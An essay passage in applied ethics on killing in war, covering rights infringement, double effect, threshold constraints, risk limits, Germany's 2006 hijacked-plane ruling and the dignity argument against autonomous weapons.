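Acting against someone's right isn't always wrong, even when the person still has that right. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished *infringing* a right, which means acting against it, from *violating* it, which means doing so without sufficient justification. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin infringes the owner's rights but probably doesn't violate them, though she still owes the owner a new window.

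Killing the crew infringes no right if they are liable. Both the air strike and the raid infringe the rights of the civilians they kill, and if the commander lacks a strong enough reason, the attack also violates those rights. Even with such a reason, the army has wronged those civilians and owes their families at least an explanation and compensation. A consequentialist might also favour compensation, but as a policy with good effects.

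### Means, side effects and soldiers' risk

Deontologists judge a killing partly by its role in the plan. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, which comes from Catholic theology, nobody may intend the death of an innocent person, as a goal or as a means to a good end. A death that someone foresees but doesn't intend can be permissible if the good is large enough.

Two examples show the difference. A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting the organs, and almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so. One person dies and five live in each case, but the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body to save the five, while turning the trolley would save the workers even if the other track were empty.

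Some deontologists judge an act by what the agent intends, and others by whether the plan uses the victim. The two tests can give different results. If the bystander turns the trolley only because he hates the man on the other track, his intention is murderous, but he still doesn't use the man to save the five. The second test is much easier to apply to software, because an inspector can check whether a plan would work without the people it kills and needn't decide whether a program has intentions.

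The air strike kills four people next door, but it would work just as well if their house were empty, and so would the raid. A fourth option arises if the commander learns that killing one innocent person, a relative of the crew's leader who lives nearby, would frighten the crew into surrendering. Someone who adds up lives would prefer this to the other three options, because only one person dies. The doctrine of double effect rules it out because the plan depends on the victim's death.

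Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between intended and collateral harm matters this much. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, questions whether there is any intrinsic moral difference between the two. Lazar thinks intentions matter, but not enough to support both a nearly absolute ban on targeting civilians and a broad permission to kill them as a side effect. He still defends the sharp rule for soldiers because they need a rule they can apply in battle.

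Walzer thought the traditional doctrine was too easy for soldiers to satisfy, since anyone can say they didn't mean to kill nearby civilians. He added that soldiers must try to reduce harm to civilians, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies wanted to destroy to stop Germany building an atomic bomb. They chose a commando raid over bombing because it was less likely to hurt civilians. More than thirty men died in the first attempt. A later raid succeeded without losses, but the Germans repaired the plant, and an American air attack then killed about twenty Norwegian civilians.

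The choice between the air strike and the raid on the launcher is similar. The raid spares three civilians, but two soldiers die. On Walzer's view, the commander can't excuse the air strike by saying that the deaths next door were unintended, since the raid could also have stopped the launcher. But Walzer didn't ask soldiers to accept unlimited risk, and he would hardly insist on the raid if it were likely to kill all 20 of them. Lazar says that soldiers must keep reducing the danger to innocent people until doing more would place an unreasonable burden on the soldiers. He would give civilians' lives significant priority, and he notes that armies generally don't.

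### Killing and letting die

If the commander holds fire, the crew will kill six people in the town. Many deontologists believe the duty not to kill is much stricter than the duty to save people from being killed by others. Consequentialist critics find this evasive, since the commander could have prevented the deaths and chose not to.

The trolley case supports the critics less than it seems to. Most people accept that the bystander may kill one person to save five, but the bystander only redirects a danger that already exists. Starting a second trolley that runs over one person on its way to block the first would be much harder to justify. The air strike is more like the second trolley, because the commander creates a new danger for people the rockets weren't going to hit, so saving six people is a rather weak reason for killing four.

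The raid does better, because the commander's side kills one civilian on average and the enemy kills the two soldiers. Still, someone who strictly applies the distinction between killing and letting die may prefer to hold fire. It also matters whose town it is, because an army that exists to protect those 60,000 people isn't a mere bystander, and they can reasonably complain if it lets them die.

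Walzer's version of double effect and the distinction between killing and letting die both favour the raid over the air strike. If the raid is impossible, they can lead to different choices. Double effect permits the air strike if stopping the launcher is important enough to justify four unintended deaths. Someone who puts more weight on the difference between killing and letting die will probably hold fire, even though six people die instead of four. An absolute ban on killing innocent people, even as a side effect, would rule out the raid and almost any modern war. Some pacifists accept such a ban, but most deontologists don't.

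### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

Germany's constitutional court faced a similar conflict between killing and saving. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed after the authorities met his demands. With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, parliament passed a law that allowed the defence minister to have a plane shot down if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. President Horst Köhler signed the law but urged the court to review it, as reported in DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006).

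The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the law after six people who often flew brought a complaint. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others". They found this incompatible with the right to life and with human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable.

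The court rejected five arguments for the law:

- **Passengers accept the risk when they board.** The judges called this an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They are doomed anyway.** A life has the same protection however little of it is left, and people on the ground can seldom be sure that nobody on board will survive.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** To say this is to treat them as things.
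- **Citizens must sometimes sacrifice themselves for the state.** The court left open whether such a duty exists, but said that these attacks did not threaten the state's existence.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The judges saw no violation of dignity if only the attackers were on board. Holding attackers responsible for their choices treats them as people who make decisions, and they can save themselves by turning back. This reasoning is close to the philosophers' idea of liability. The court still struck down the whole law because the constitution didn't let the federal government use military weapons for this kind of emergency.

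The judgment is open to serious criticism. By the usual test, the passengers aren't a means, since shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground just as well if the passengers' seats were empty. Their deaths look more like a side effect. The court seems to have meant more broadly that the state may not decide on its own authority to give up some innocent people's lives for others. But a state that does nothing may also be giving up the people on the ground, and the court's answer to this objection depends on the difference between killing and letting die.

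The ban also may not protect passengers very much in practice. The court didn't decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, and in 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would give it in an extreme emergency.

The court also limited its reasoning to military action "outside of a state of war", so it doesn't settle whether the commander may order the air strike on the launcher.

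In 2017 a German government commission applied similar principles to self-driving cars. It said that in an unavoidable accident the software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and must not offset victims against one another. But it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, as long as the people who create the risk don't sacrifice people who aren't involved in creating it. These rules are easiest to reconcile if the programming makes everyone on the road safer before anyone knows who will be in an accident. The people next to the launcher have no such assurance, because the air strike gives each of them a 1 in 2 chance of dying for the benefit of people in the town.

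### One killing to prevent five

If a militia is about to murder five villagers, and a commander can stop this only by murdering a sixth, most deontologists say the commander must refuse. But if murdering innocent people is so terrible, it seems strange to insist on a rule that leads to more of it. Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*.

One reply is that moral duties are personal. The commander must not murder anyone, and the militia is responsible for its own murders. Critics call this self-absorbed because it puts the commander's innocence above five lives. The reply also doesn't cover every case. Suppose a programmer has made an error that will cause five drones to kill five civilians tomorrow, and she can stop them only by making a sixth drone kill someone today. All six killings would be hers. Many deontologists would still say that she must not kill the sixth person, so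 they need a reason besides the difference between her acts and other people's.

Kamm bases her reply on the victim's status. If it were permissible to murder one person to prevent five murders, everyone would be someone whom others may kill whenever that would prevent more murders. The ban gives all six people a higher status, including the five it fails to save, so it isn't just about the commander's conscience. But the six might still prefer not to have it. If none of them knew whether they would be the one or among the five, each would have a 5 in 6 chance of dying under the ban and a 1 in 6 chance without it.

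A deontologist can also deny that five wrongs add up to something worse than one. This removes the paradox, but it leads back to Taurek's proposal to flip a coin when choosing between saving one person and saving five.

### When the cost is a catastrophe

An absolute ban is hardest to defend when the alternative is a disaster. If the launcher carried a nuclear warhead that would kill all 60,000 people in the town, few people would hold fire to spare the eight next door. Many deontologists therefore accept only *threshold constraints*, which Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines as bans that hold only up to a threshold. A better total does not justify breaking the ban until that threshold is passed, after which preventing the disaster takes priority.

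Choosing the threshold is difficult. If it is 1,000 lives, the commander may not kill an innocent person to save 999 people, but may do so if one more person is in the town. Defenders can reply that the boundary is vague but real, like the one between a hill and a mountain. This is reasonable in a discussion of ethics, but someone writing software would need to pick a number or leave the decision to a person.

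Walzer's version is the *supreme emergency*. He thought a state could deliberately attack civilians only if it faced an imminent and extraordinary danger, such as a Nazi victory in Europe. In his view, Britain may have been in that position when it fought Germany almost alone and had few other ways to strike back, so the early bombing of German cities might have been excusable. But he thought the emergency had passed by the later years of the war, when the heaviest raids took place.

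Primoratz finds Walzer's exception too vague and proposes a narrower one, for a "moral disaster", under which deliberately killing civilians is *almost* absolutely wrong. That seems wise, since governments at war easily come to believe that their situation is exceptional. The ordinary launcher falls far short of both exceptions, so the commander may not kill the crew leader's relative to save six people. The air strike falls under the looser test of proportionality, because the deaths next door would be unintended.

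### How likely is too likely?

The examples so far assume that the commander knows who is innocent. In practice, a person on a rooftop may be a spotter for the launcher or someone fixing an aerial. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what an absolute ban on killing innocent people implies when innocence is uncertain. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose.

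Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers to how likely a target's innocence must be to rule out an attack. If any chance of innocence is enough, soldiers can never shoot, because they can never be completely certain of a target's guilt. If only certainty of innocence is enough, the ban almost never applies. The remaining answer is a limit in between, such as a 10% chance of innocence.

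Double effect doesn't avoid the problem. A pilot may be sure that he doesn't intend to harm bystanders, but he does intend to kill the person he aims at, and he can be wrong about who that is.

A fixed limit also produces odd results when attacks are combined. Suppose two people on two rooftops each have an 8% chance of being innocent. With a limit of 10%, the commander may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%, so shooting both seems to be forbidden. The problem is much worse for an autonomous weapon that attacks many targets. Even if each target has only a 1% chance of being innocent, after 100 independent attacks there is a 63% chance that the weapon has killed at least one innocent person.

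Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that the limit should apply to each person separately, because the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each of the two people on a rooftop can object to their own 8% chance of being wrongly killed, but not to the combined 15% chance. This fits the separateness of persons well. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, similarly defend some autonomous weapons by asking whether they distribute risk fairly, without relying on total welfare.

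Huemer thinks that limits for each person can go badly wrong. Imagine a soldier in a just war who can end it, and save far more lives than he takes, in one of three ways:

1. He shoots the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
2. He bombs a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent, and otherwise they are all combatants.
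3. He has a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroys it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

A 10% limit on each person's risk of death forbids only the first option, although it is clearly the least bad. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has a 10% chance of dying, which is within the limit. A deontologist could add another rule against killing large numbers of people, but then the total would matter again.

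Even without such cases, it is hard to say why the limit should be 10% rather than 9% or 11%. Nye cites a report by Gregory McNeal that the US military, when planning air and artillery attacks in advance, aims to keep the probability of serious or lethal wounds to non-combatants below 1 in 10. The air strike on the launcher would far exceed that, since each person next door would have a 1 in 2 chance of dying. But the military's figure is a policy choice, and someone who believes in an absolute duty needs a moral reason for setting the limit there.

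Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option is clearly better than another if it is at least as likely to produce an outcome of any given quality or better, and more likely to do so for at least one level of quality. In a shooting, an absolutist might rank the possible outcomes, from worst to best, as killing an innocent person, sparing a combatant, killing a combatant, and sparing an innocent person. Under this ranking, the principle favors holding fire if there is at least a 50% chance that the target is innocent.

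Tarsney's 50% figure is a real achievement because it isn't arbitrary, but it protects civilians very weakly in war. His principle alone wouldn't forbid an army from shooting everyone with a 49% chance of being a civilian, which would horrify most deontologists. The figure also depends on the ranking, and he gives 50% only for the simplest case.

Huemer would give up absolute duties and let the weight of a duty shrink with the probability that it applies. Suppose someone thinks that deliberately killing an innocent person is wrong unless it saves more than 50 lives. For them, a 10% chance that the target is innocent weighs as much as 5 lives. If shooting the person on the rooftop would save 6 people, the shot is permissible up to a 12% chance that the person is innocent. If it would save only one, the limit falls to 2%. The limit therefore varies with how much is at stake. An absolutist can't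 accept this, because if 51 lives depended on the shot, the soldier could fire at someone he knew to be innocent.

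## Is a person wronged by being killed on a machine's decision?

Suppose the commander decides on the air strike against the rocket launcher and has two aircraft available. In one, a pilot would look at the launcher through a camera and decide whether to fire. The other is an autonomous weapon that would find the launcher and fire without human approval. Both carry the same missile, which would kill the three crew members and, on average, four of the eight people next door.

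Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that a machine wrongs a person by deciding to kill them, even if the target is lawful and the machine kills no more people than a human pilot would. They see this as a strong reason to prefer the pilot, though someone who only adds up lives would have no reason to.

The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun tower for guarding the border with North Korea, allows almost exactly this comparison. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how it detects and tracks intruders by itself, with or without supervision. Under supervision it fires only when a person gives the command; otherwise it decides alone. If the critics are right, a soldier who turns off the supervision can wrong an intruder even if the gun would also have shot that intruder under supervision.

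### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, put the argument to governments in a 2013 report for the United Nations, as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He asked whether it would be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. If it would, he wrote, nothing else could justify using them, however good the technology became. He drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who had argued in 2012 that the law of war already assumes a human decision to kill. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

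1. Killing someone is arbitrary, and therefore wrong, unless it rests on a considered judgment that takes the victim seriously as a person.
2. A machine cannot make that judgment, because it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks its own target, no human being makes the judgment about that target either.
4. So it is wrong to leave the decision to the machine.

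Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that Asaro stresses the killer's duty to think before taking a life, while Heyns stresses the victim's right to be treated as a "complete and unique" human being. A person can appeal to a soldier's humanity, but cannot even hope for a change of heart from a machine, which applies rules that a programmer wrote months earlier or that it derived from past cases.

Heyns compared killing with other serious decisions. Tennis uses machines to call the lines, but courts don't use them to reach verdicts, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. The comparison has some force. If a judge convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin, the man still has a complaint even though the verdict is correct, because nobody considered his case. But war differs from a trial in this respect, since the law allows an army to bomb enemy soldiers in their sleep without giving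 them a hearing.

Some of Heyns's other reasons aren't about the victim. He wanted somebody to bear the moral burden of every death, and he thought that leaders who had personally made the major decisions of the two world wars founded the United Nations partly because they had felt that burden. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, similarly argue that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who do it as well as the people who die, because it makes killing official and routine. These are good reasons to worry, but they concern what happens to soldiers and governments over time, so a consequentialist could accept all of them without believing that the intruder at the border has suffered a special wrong.

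### Nagel and Sparrow on respect

Sparrow offers a more careful account of that wrong. He starts from Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*, in which Nagel argued that some limits on warfare are more than useful conventions. Nagel held that hostility, even in war, is a relation between people and has to suit its target. If a taxi driver overcharges a passenger, the passenger may argue about the fare, but may not insult the driver's race or slash his tyres, because those acts attack the driver without addressing what he did.

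In war, Nagel's principle limits both whom soldiers may attack and how. A soldier who shoots a man throwing grenades at him is responding to what that man is doing, whereas bombing the man's family to break his will treats them as a means of putting pressure on him. The principle also rules out weapons meant to maim or disfigure an enemy when stopping him would be enough. Nagel wrote that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". The victim should be able to recognise himself as the person the act was meant for.

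Sparrow takes this to mean that telling combatants from civilians is more than a sorting task. An attacker who asks whether a person has a right not to be attacked already acknowledges that person's humanity. If an autonomous weapon makes the choice, the attacker's side of this relationship is missing. In a sense, nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and Sparrow finds that profoundly disrespectful.

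He then raises a serious doubt about his own argument. It assumes that the robot is the killer, but the robot may be only a tool that an officer uses to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away seldom knows who is there. Someone who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill, because it isn't yet determined who will step on it. If these people can still stand in a relation of respect to their victims, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon apparently can too.

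Sparrow doesn't find this comparison entirely reassuring, since many people are uneasy about mines as well. He also notices that the weapons' supporters praise the machine for making complex decisions alone, but call it a mere tool when someone asks about respect or responsibility. The more it decides for itself, the harder it is to believe that the officer's intention reaches the victim through it. But he suspects this point depends on a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have.

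So Sparrow falls back on a weaker claim. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention, and conventions can still bind people. Cutting up a dead soldier's body causes the soldier no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Societies differ on which acts count as desecration, but the duty not to desecrate the dead varies much less. He thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. As long as they do, an officer who sends one expresses disrespect, even if the officer, rather than the robot, is the real killer.

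Defenders of the weapons reply that a missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's tool, the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it carries.

That answer seems right, but the appeal to convention is awkward because conventions can change. If armies used these weapons for thirty years and people got used to them, sending one might no longer express contempt, and Sparrow's fallback argument would no longer apply. He admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics would like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to support a ban. He points out that campaigners had to argue for a long time before people came to see chemical weapons as evil in themselves.

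Nagel's principle also protects some victims better than others. It applies most directly to the rocket crew, whom the commander may lawfully kill, because the attack is aimed at them. The people next door die as a side effect, and neither the pilot nor the machine directs any hostility at them. Sparrow extends the idea of respect to them through the rule of proportionality, but the crew still has the clearest complaint about a robot's decision.

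### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the common aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a machine that follows such a list will eventually go badly wrong. The second is that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons.

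"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" describes a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When his country fights a just war against an army from that group, he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people would object to sending him, although his conduct is faultless. The paper also describes a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in killing but doesn't see another person's death as any reason to hold back. A machine is more like the sociopath than the racist, because it has no hatred to act on.

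It isn't clear that the sociopath wrongs the people he kills. A commander might keep him out of the army because he is dangerous or corrupts his comrades. Ordinary soldiers also fire for many reasons, including fear of a court martial and loyalty to the man beside them, and few people think that killing a lawful target becomes a wrong because the conscript who fired was thinking about his pay. Purves and his co-authors could say that the conscript is at least able to respond to better reasons, and would probably stop if he saw a child. A machine might stop for the child too, in which case it would matter why it stopped.

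Anyone who makes this objection also has to answer Sparrow's question about who does the killing. If the machine is a tool, the reasons that matter are the commander's, and those may be very good.

### Does the killer have to be conscious?

Haiden (2025) argues in a prize essay, *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, that critics have misdescribed what bothers them. They complain that the machines are mindless, but Haiden imagines a very capable machine that thinks hard about how to preserve life, takes great risks with itself and kills only to protect others. It would give more consideration to human life than an exhausted soldier does. Haiden doubts that this would satisfy Heyns, and concludes that the missing element must be consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be a person but not to be the machine.

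He borrows an account of dignity from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. A customer may be tempted to treat a waiter as a minor character in the customer's day. On reflection, the customer realises that the waiter experiences a whole life from the inside, as the customer does, and that contempt is out of place. A machine without experience can't recognise this in the way people do, and although it may value the waiter highly, it can do so only as an object.

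Haiden's version explains why better software wouldn't remove the objection. It also makes the objection very hard to check, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. And consciousness alone can't qualify someone to decide whom to kill. A dog is almost certainly conscious, but nobody would feel respected if an army trained dogs to choose which people to kill. The decision seems to require moral understanding as well.

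Haiden himself does not think the argument succeeds. He compares the robot to a music critic who has no feeling for music. A newspaper that sends her to review a piano recital slights the pianist, however conscientious her review. But the pianist may not mind if she has many readers and will help his career. Haiden concludes that using a machine doesn't necessarily violate anyone's dignity, because what an act expresses depends partly on the story people tell about it.

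### Artillery, mines and frightened soldiers

If killing is wrong whenever nobody has thought about the particular victim, much of ordinary warfare is wrong. Artillery crews fire at areas on a map, and a terrified nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint shoots at a shape in a car. Neither makes a considered judgment about the individuals they may kill, and the law of war doesn't require artillery crews to make one.

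A defender of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn those killings too. Heyns thought the lack of human judgment was among the reasons for banning landmines. But if the argument also covers artillery, it is no longer an objection specific to autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She thinks autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, but so do other weapons that cause extreme suffering, and some people would say the same of all war.

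Defenders of the dignity argument can also reply that the gunner's commander chose the map square and could have thought about who might be in it. But the commander who chose where and when to launch the robot had the same chance. Defenders therefore have to specify how soon before the killing a person must make the judgment, and how detailed it must be. A commander who orders an autonomous aircraft to destroy one particular launcher that he has seen on a screen has made nearly the same judgment as if he had sent a pilot. If he instead orders it to patrol a province for a week and destroy whatever launchers it finds, he has judged a type of target and knows nothing about the crews.

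Decision-support systems raise the same problem. An officer who approves an attack after forty seconds has formally decided, but Heyns wanted someone to take the time to think about the particular case. By that standard, killing someone on a hasty approval wrongs them almost as much as leaving the decision to an unsupervised robot, so the dignity argument is a poor defence of any system in which a human merely signs off on attacks.

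Heyns conceded that soldiers are capable of depravity, but his better reply was that they sometimes show mercy that the law doesn't require. Engineers can also set a machine's standard above the legal minimum, for example by programming a robot to hold fire against anyone who drops a weapon. Haiden argues that surrendering to such a machine might be safer and less humiliating than surrendering to angry men. A person facing the gun would probably choose the reliable rule, though some people would understandably still want mercy from somebody who was free to refuse it.

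### Would the victim care?

Now suppose the autonomous aircraft aims a little better than the pilot and kills, on average, three of the eight people next door instead of four. Each person's chance of dying falls from 1 in 2 to 3 in 8, so all eight have reason to want the machine. If Heyns is right that the objection overrides everything else, the commander must still send the pilot, and on average one more person will die for the sake of the victims' dignity.

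Sparrow discusses the claim that civilians in war zones would accept robots if the alternative were more destructive. He replies that their consent counts for little, because an army that offers people a choice between its robots and its badly trained teenagers is threatening them either way, and they may have had no part in causing the war. He is right that this isn't free consent. But a commander can see without it that the machine is less bad for them, and if they can't avoid being wronged, they can still have a claim to the lesser wrong.

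Defenders can also deny that a wrong has to matter to the victim in this way. People can wrong the dead by mutilating them, and Haiden mentions that cheating on a partner wrongs the partner even if they never find out. So a robot might wrong a person who dies without knowing what fired the missile. These examples show that unnoticed wrongs are possible, but not that avoiding one is worth a life. Hardly anyone would let a living person die to prevent the mutilation of a corpse.

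It is more plausible to treat dignity as one serious reason among others. It could then settle the choice between two aircraft that would kill the same number of people, and perhaps justify somewhat greater risks to the army's equipment or plans. But it would no longer be an objection that holds however many lives the machines save, as Heyns wanted.

### What "dignity" means

Part of the difficulty is that "dignity" has two meanings. Sharkey points out that people speak of it both as something that guards in a concentration camp took from their prisoners and as something that nobody can take away. The usual solution is to separate a person's inviolable worth from the standing and self-respect that humiliation can destroy. The argument about robots has to be about inviolable worth, since a missile that arrives without warning leaves no time for humiliation. A machine can't remove that worth,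 so the complaint must be that using the machine fails to honour it.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey summarises, thinks people use "dignity" so loosely that calling something a violation of dignity means little more than calling it immoral. He would limit the term to a few individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. On this view, being killed by a robot does not in itself violate a soldier's dignity. Civilians who live for months in fear of unpredictable machines overhead may have a real complaint, because such fear can resemble torture, but remotely piloted drones can cause it too.

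Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that asserting a threat to dignity without independent evidence begs the question. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether some autonomous weapons could, under some conditions, show people basic respect.

Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She cites the president of KAIST, a South Korean university, who promised after a threatened boycott that it would do no research "counter to human dignity". The promise sounded good but didn't make clear which military projects the university would turn down. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) instead advise putting dignity first. This has an advantage for a campaign, because engineers can fix a machine that confuses tractors with tanks, but greater accuracy doesn't answer the objection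 that a machine should not make the decision at all.

### Can the machines of 2026 make the judgment?

In 2018, Sharkey herself was most convinced by the argument that machines lack the understanding to tell civilians from combatants or judge what is morally acceptable, and she saw no good reason to expect programming or training to supply it. The general AI models of 2026 can examine a picture of an armed man, consider whether he is guarding sheep, surrendering or preparing an ambush, and explain what would change their assessment. Nobody gave them a complete list of rules for this. The objection that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list is therefore much weaker, although a cheap drone may carry far simpler software.

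Whether these models make moral judgments depends on what a moral judgment is. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes it as the place where thought becomes practical, so that a belief about what is right also moves someone to act. A weapon that held fire because it concluded a man was surrendering would have something that works this way, though it might feel nothing and care about nothing. Renic and Schwarz say that people should not be prey to systems that can't properly assess their moral worth. Current models can sometimes do this in the sense of reaching a sound verdict for good reasons, but nobody knows how to show that any machine can appreciate from the inside what a person would lose by being killed.

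Another question is whose judgment the decision reflects. A soldier can refuse a shameful order, whereas an army can change a model's decisions by rewriting its instructions. Developers can train a model to refuse some orders too, but its refusals then follow a policy the developers chose.

The dignity argument applies best to weapons that choose their victims too independently to be tools but don't understand enough to judge whether to kill them. A very simple weapon looks like a tool, so the human who launches it makes that judgment, as with a cruise missile. As AI progresses, a very sophisticated weapon might be able to make the judgment itself. Many of the weapons that armies can afford to build in large numbers probably fall between these two. People who think only a conscious being may decide to kill will apply the argument to even the most capable models.

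### Who holds the view in public life

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Germany and the Holy See pressed the dignity argument especially strongly at UN talks in 2014 and 2015. Campaigners still use it. Human Rights Watch says that autonomous weapons would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life "because they are not living beings". That reason needs more support, since being alive is not enough for moral understanding and is not obviously necessary for it. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch backed a proposal to prohibit systems that "lack meaningful human control or target people".

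The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called such targeting a moral line that humanity must not cross. Such a ban fits the dignity argument well. It would still allow a system that only shoots down rockets, since destroying a rocket does not violate anyone's dignity.

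Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, his successor, Leo XIV, criticised political and military leaders for escaping responsibility by handing decisions about life and death to machines. His criticism is closer to Asaro's version of the argument than to Heyns's, because it is about what the people who order the killing owe, whether or not the person who dies would have noticed any difference.

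## Can duties to each person permit machines that sometimes kill civilians?

Any autonomous weapon that armies use on a large scale will sometimes kill civilians by mistake. People who judge by the total number of lives saved can accept this if the weapon saves more people than it kills. People who believe in duties to each person can't justify the deaths this way, because each civilian shot by mistake had a right not to be shot, however many others the weapon spared.

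Simpson and Müller think that duties to each person can permit machines that sometimes kill civilians. They ask how an army could justify the risk to each civilian it endangers, rather than considering total welfare. They were answering Sparrow's 2007 argument that robots would commit wrongful killings for which nobody could be responsible. They reply that the people who build, approve and send the robots remain responsible, but that some of the deaths would be nobody's fault.

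### How reliable does a weapon have to be?

Simpson and Müller start with ordinary engineering. A bridge might have to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and survive a magnitude 5 earthquake. They use *tolerance level* to mean how reliable a system morally has to be. This level depends on what the system costs to build, how useful it is, how much harm a failure would do, and who would be harmed.

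If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and if it collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck across it, the driver is. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because making it strong enough would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

A single failure doesn't show whether some products are reliable enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine is acceptable if it makes no more than 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. If one patient, Andy, hallucinates, doctors can't tell from his case alone whether the drug meets that standard. The manufacturer is still responsible, since it knew the drug could cause hallucinations, and it may owe Andy compensation. But it isn't to blame if the drug meets the standard.

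A robot is more like the drug than the bridge. If morality allowed the robot to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for that one death. The attack would infringe the victim's right without violating it. But somebody would be to blame if the manufacturer had built the robot badly, the government had failed to regulate it, or a commander had used it in conditions it wasn't designed for.

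Sparrow suspects that a "merely statistical" ability to tell civilians from soldiers does not fulfil our duties to each non-combatant. Simpson and Müller therefore have to show that the tolerance level for robots isn't *strict*, meaning that not every wrongful death is somebody's fault. This is harder to show for robots than for bridges, because people who cross a bridge choose to do so and benefit from it. Enemy civilians never agreed to the robots and seem to gain nothing from them, while the soldiers who use them stay out of danger.

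### Fewer deaths, or less risk for each person?

Simpson and Müller make this objection precise using policies E and F from Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), and later add their own policies, G and H. A population of 20 million faces some danger, which the government can reduce in different ways.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
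| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

If E and F are the only choices, someone who adds up lives picks F, because nine fewer people die. But F makes a million people five times more likely to die than if the government had done nothing, so that everyone else can be safer. Lenman's *Precaution Thesis* rules this out. It requires anyone who puts others at risk to take all reasonable precautions, and to aim them at the safety of each affected person, in a way that person has reason to accept. The unlucky million have no reason to accept F, while E makes everyone safer.

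Robots look like policy F, since they seem to move risk from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians in a war would be in danger from human soldiers even without robots. Robots make a civilian safer if the risk of wrongful death from a force that includes them (*r*₂) is lower than the risk from an all-human force (*r*₁). Similarly, a dam above a village creates a new danger, because it may burst, but the villagers still gain if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

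On this view, robots are closer to policy G, with soldiers as the people whose risk disappears and enemy civilians as the people whose risk is halved. Policy H would be fairer, and Simpson and Müller agree that a government should choose it over G if it can. They think an army can't, because robots remove the soldiers' risk but leave the civilians with some. Rejecting G as unfair would leave people in danger because others can't be made equally safe. By the same reasoning, Oskar Schindler should not have saved anyone from the Holocaust unless he could save everyone.

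They concluded with two conditions, that machines must pose less risk to enemy civilians than human forces would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They thought robots could probably meet both in some places, such as under the sea, or in areas where the Islamic State group drove pick-up trucks with machine guns mounted on the back.

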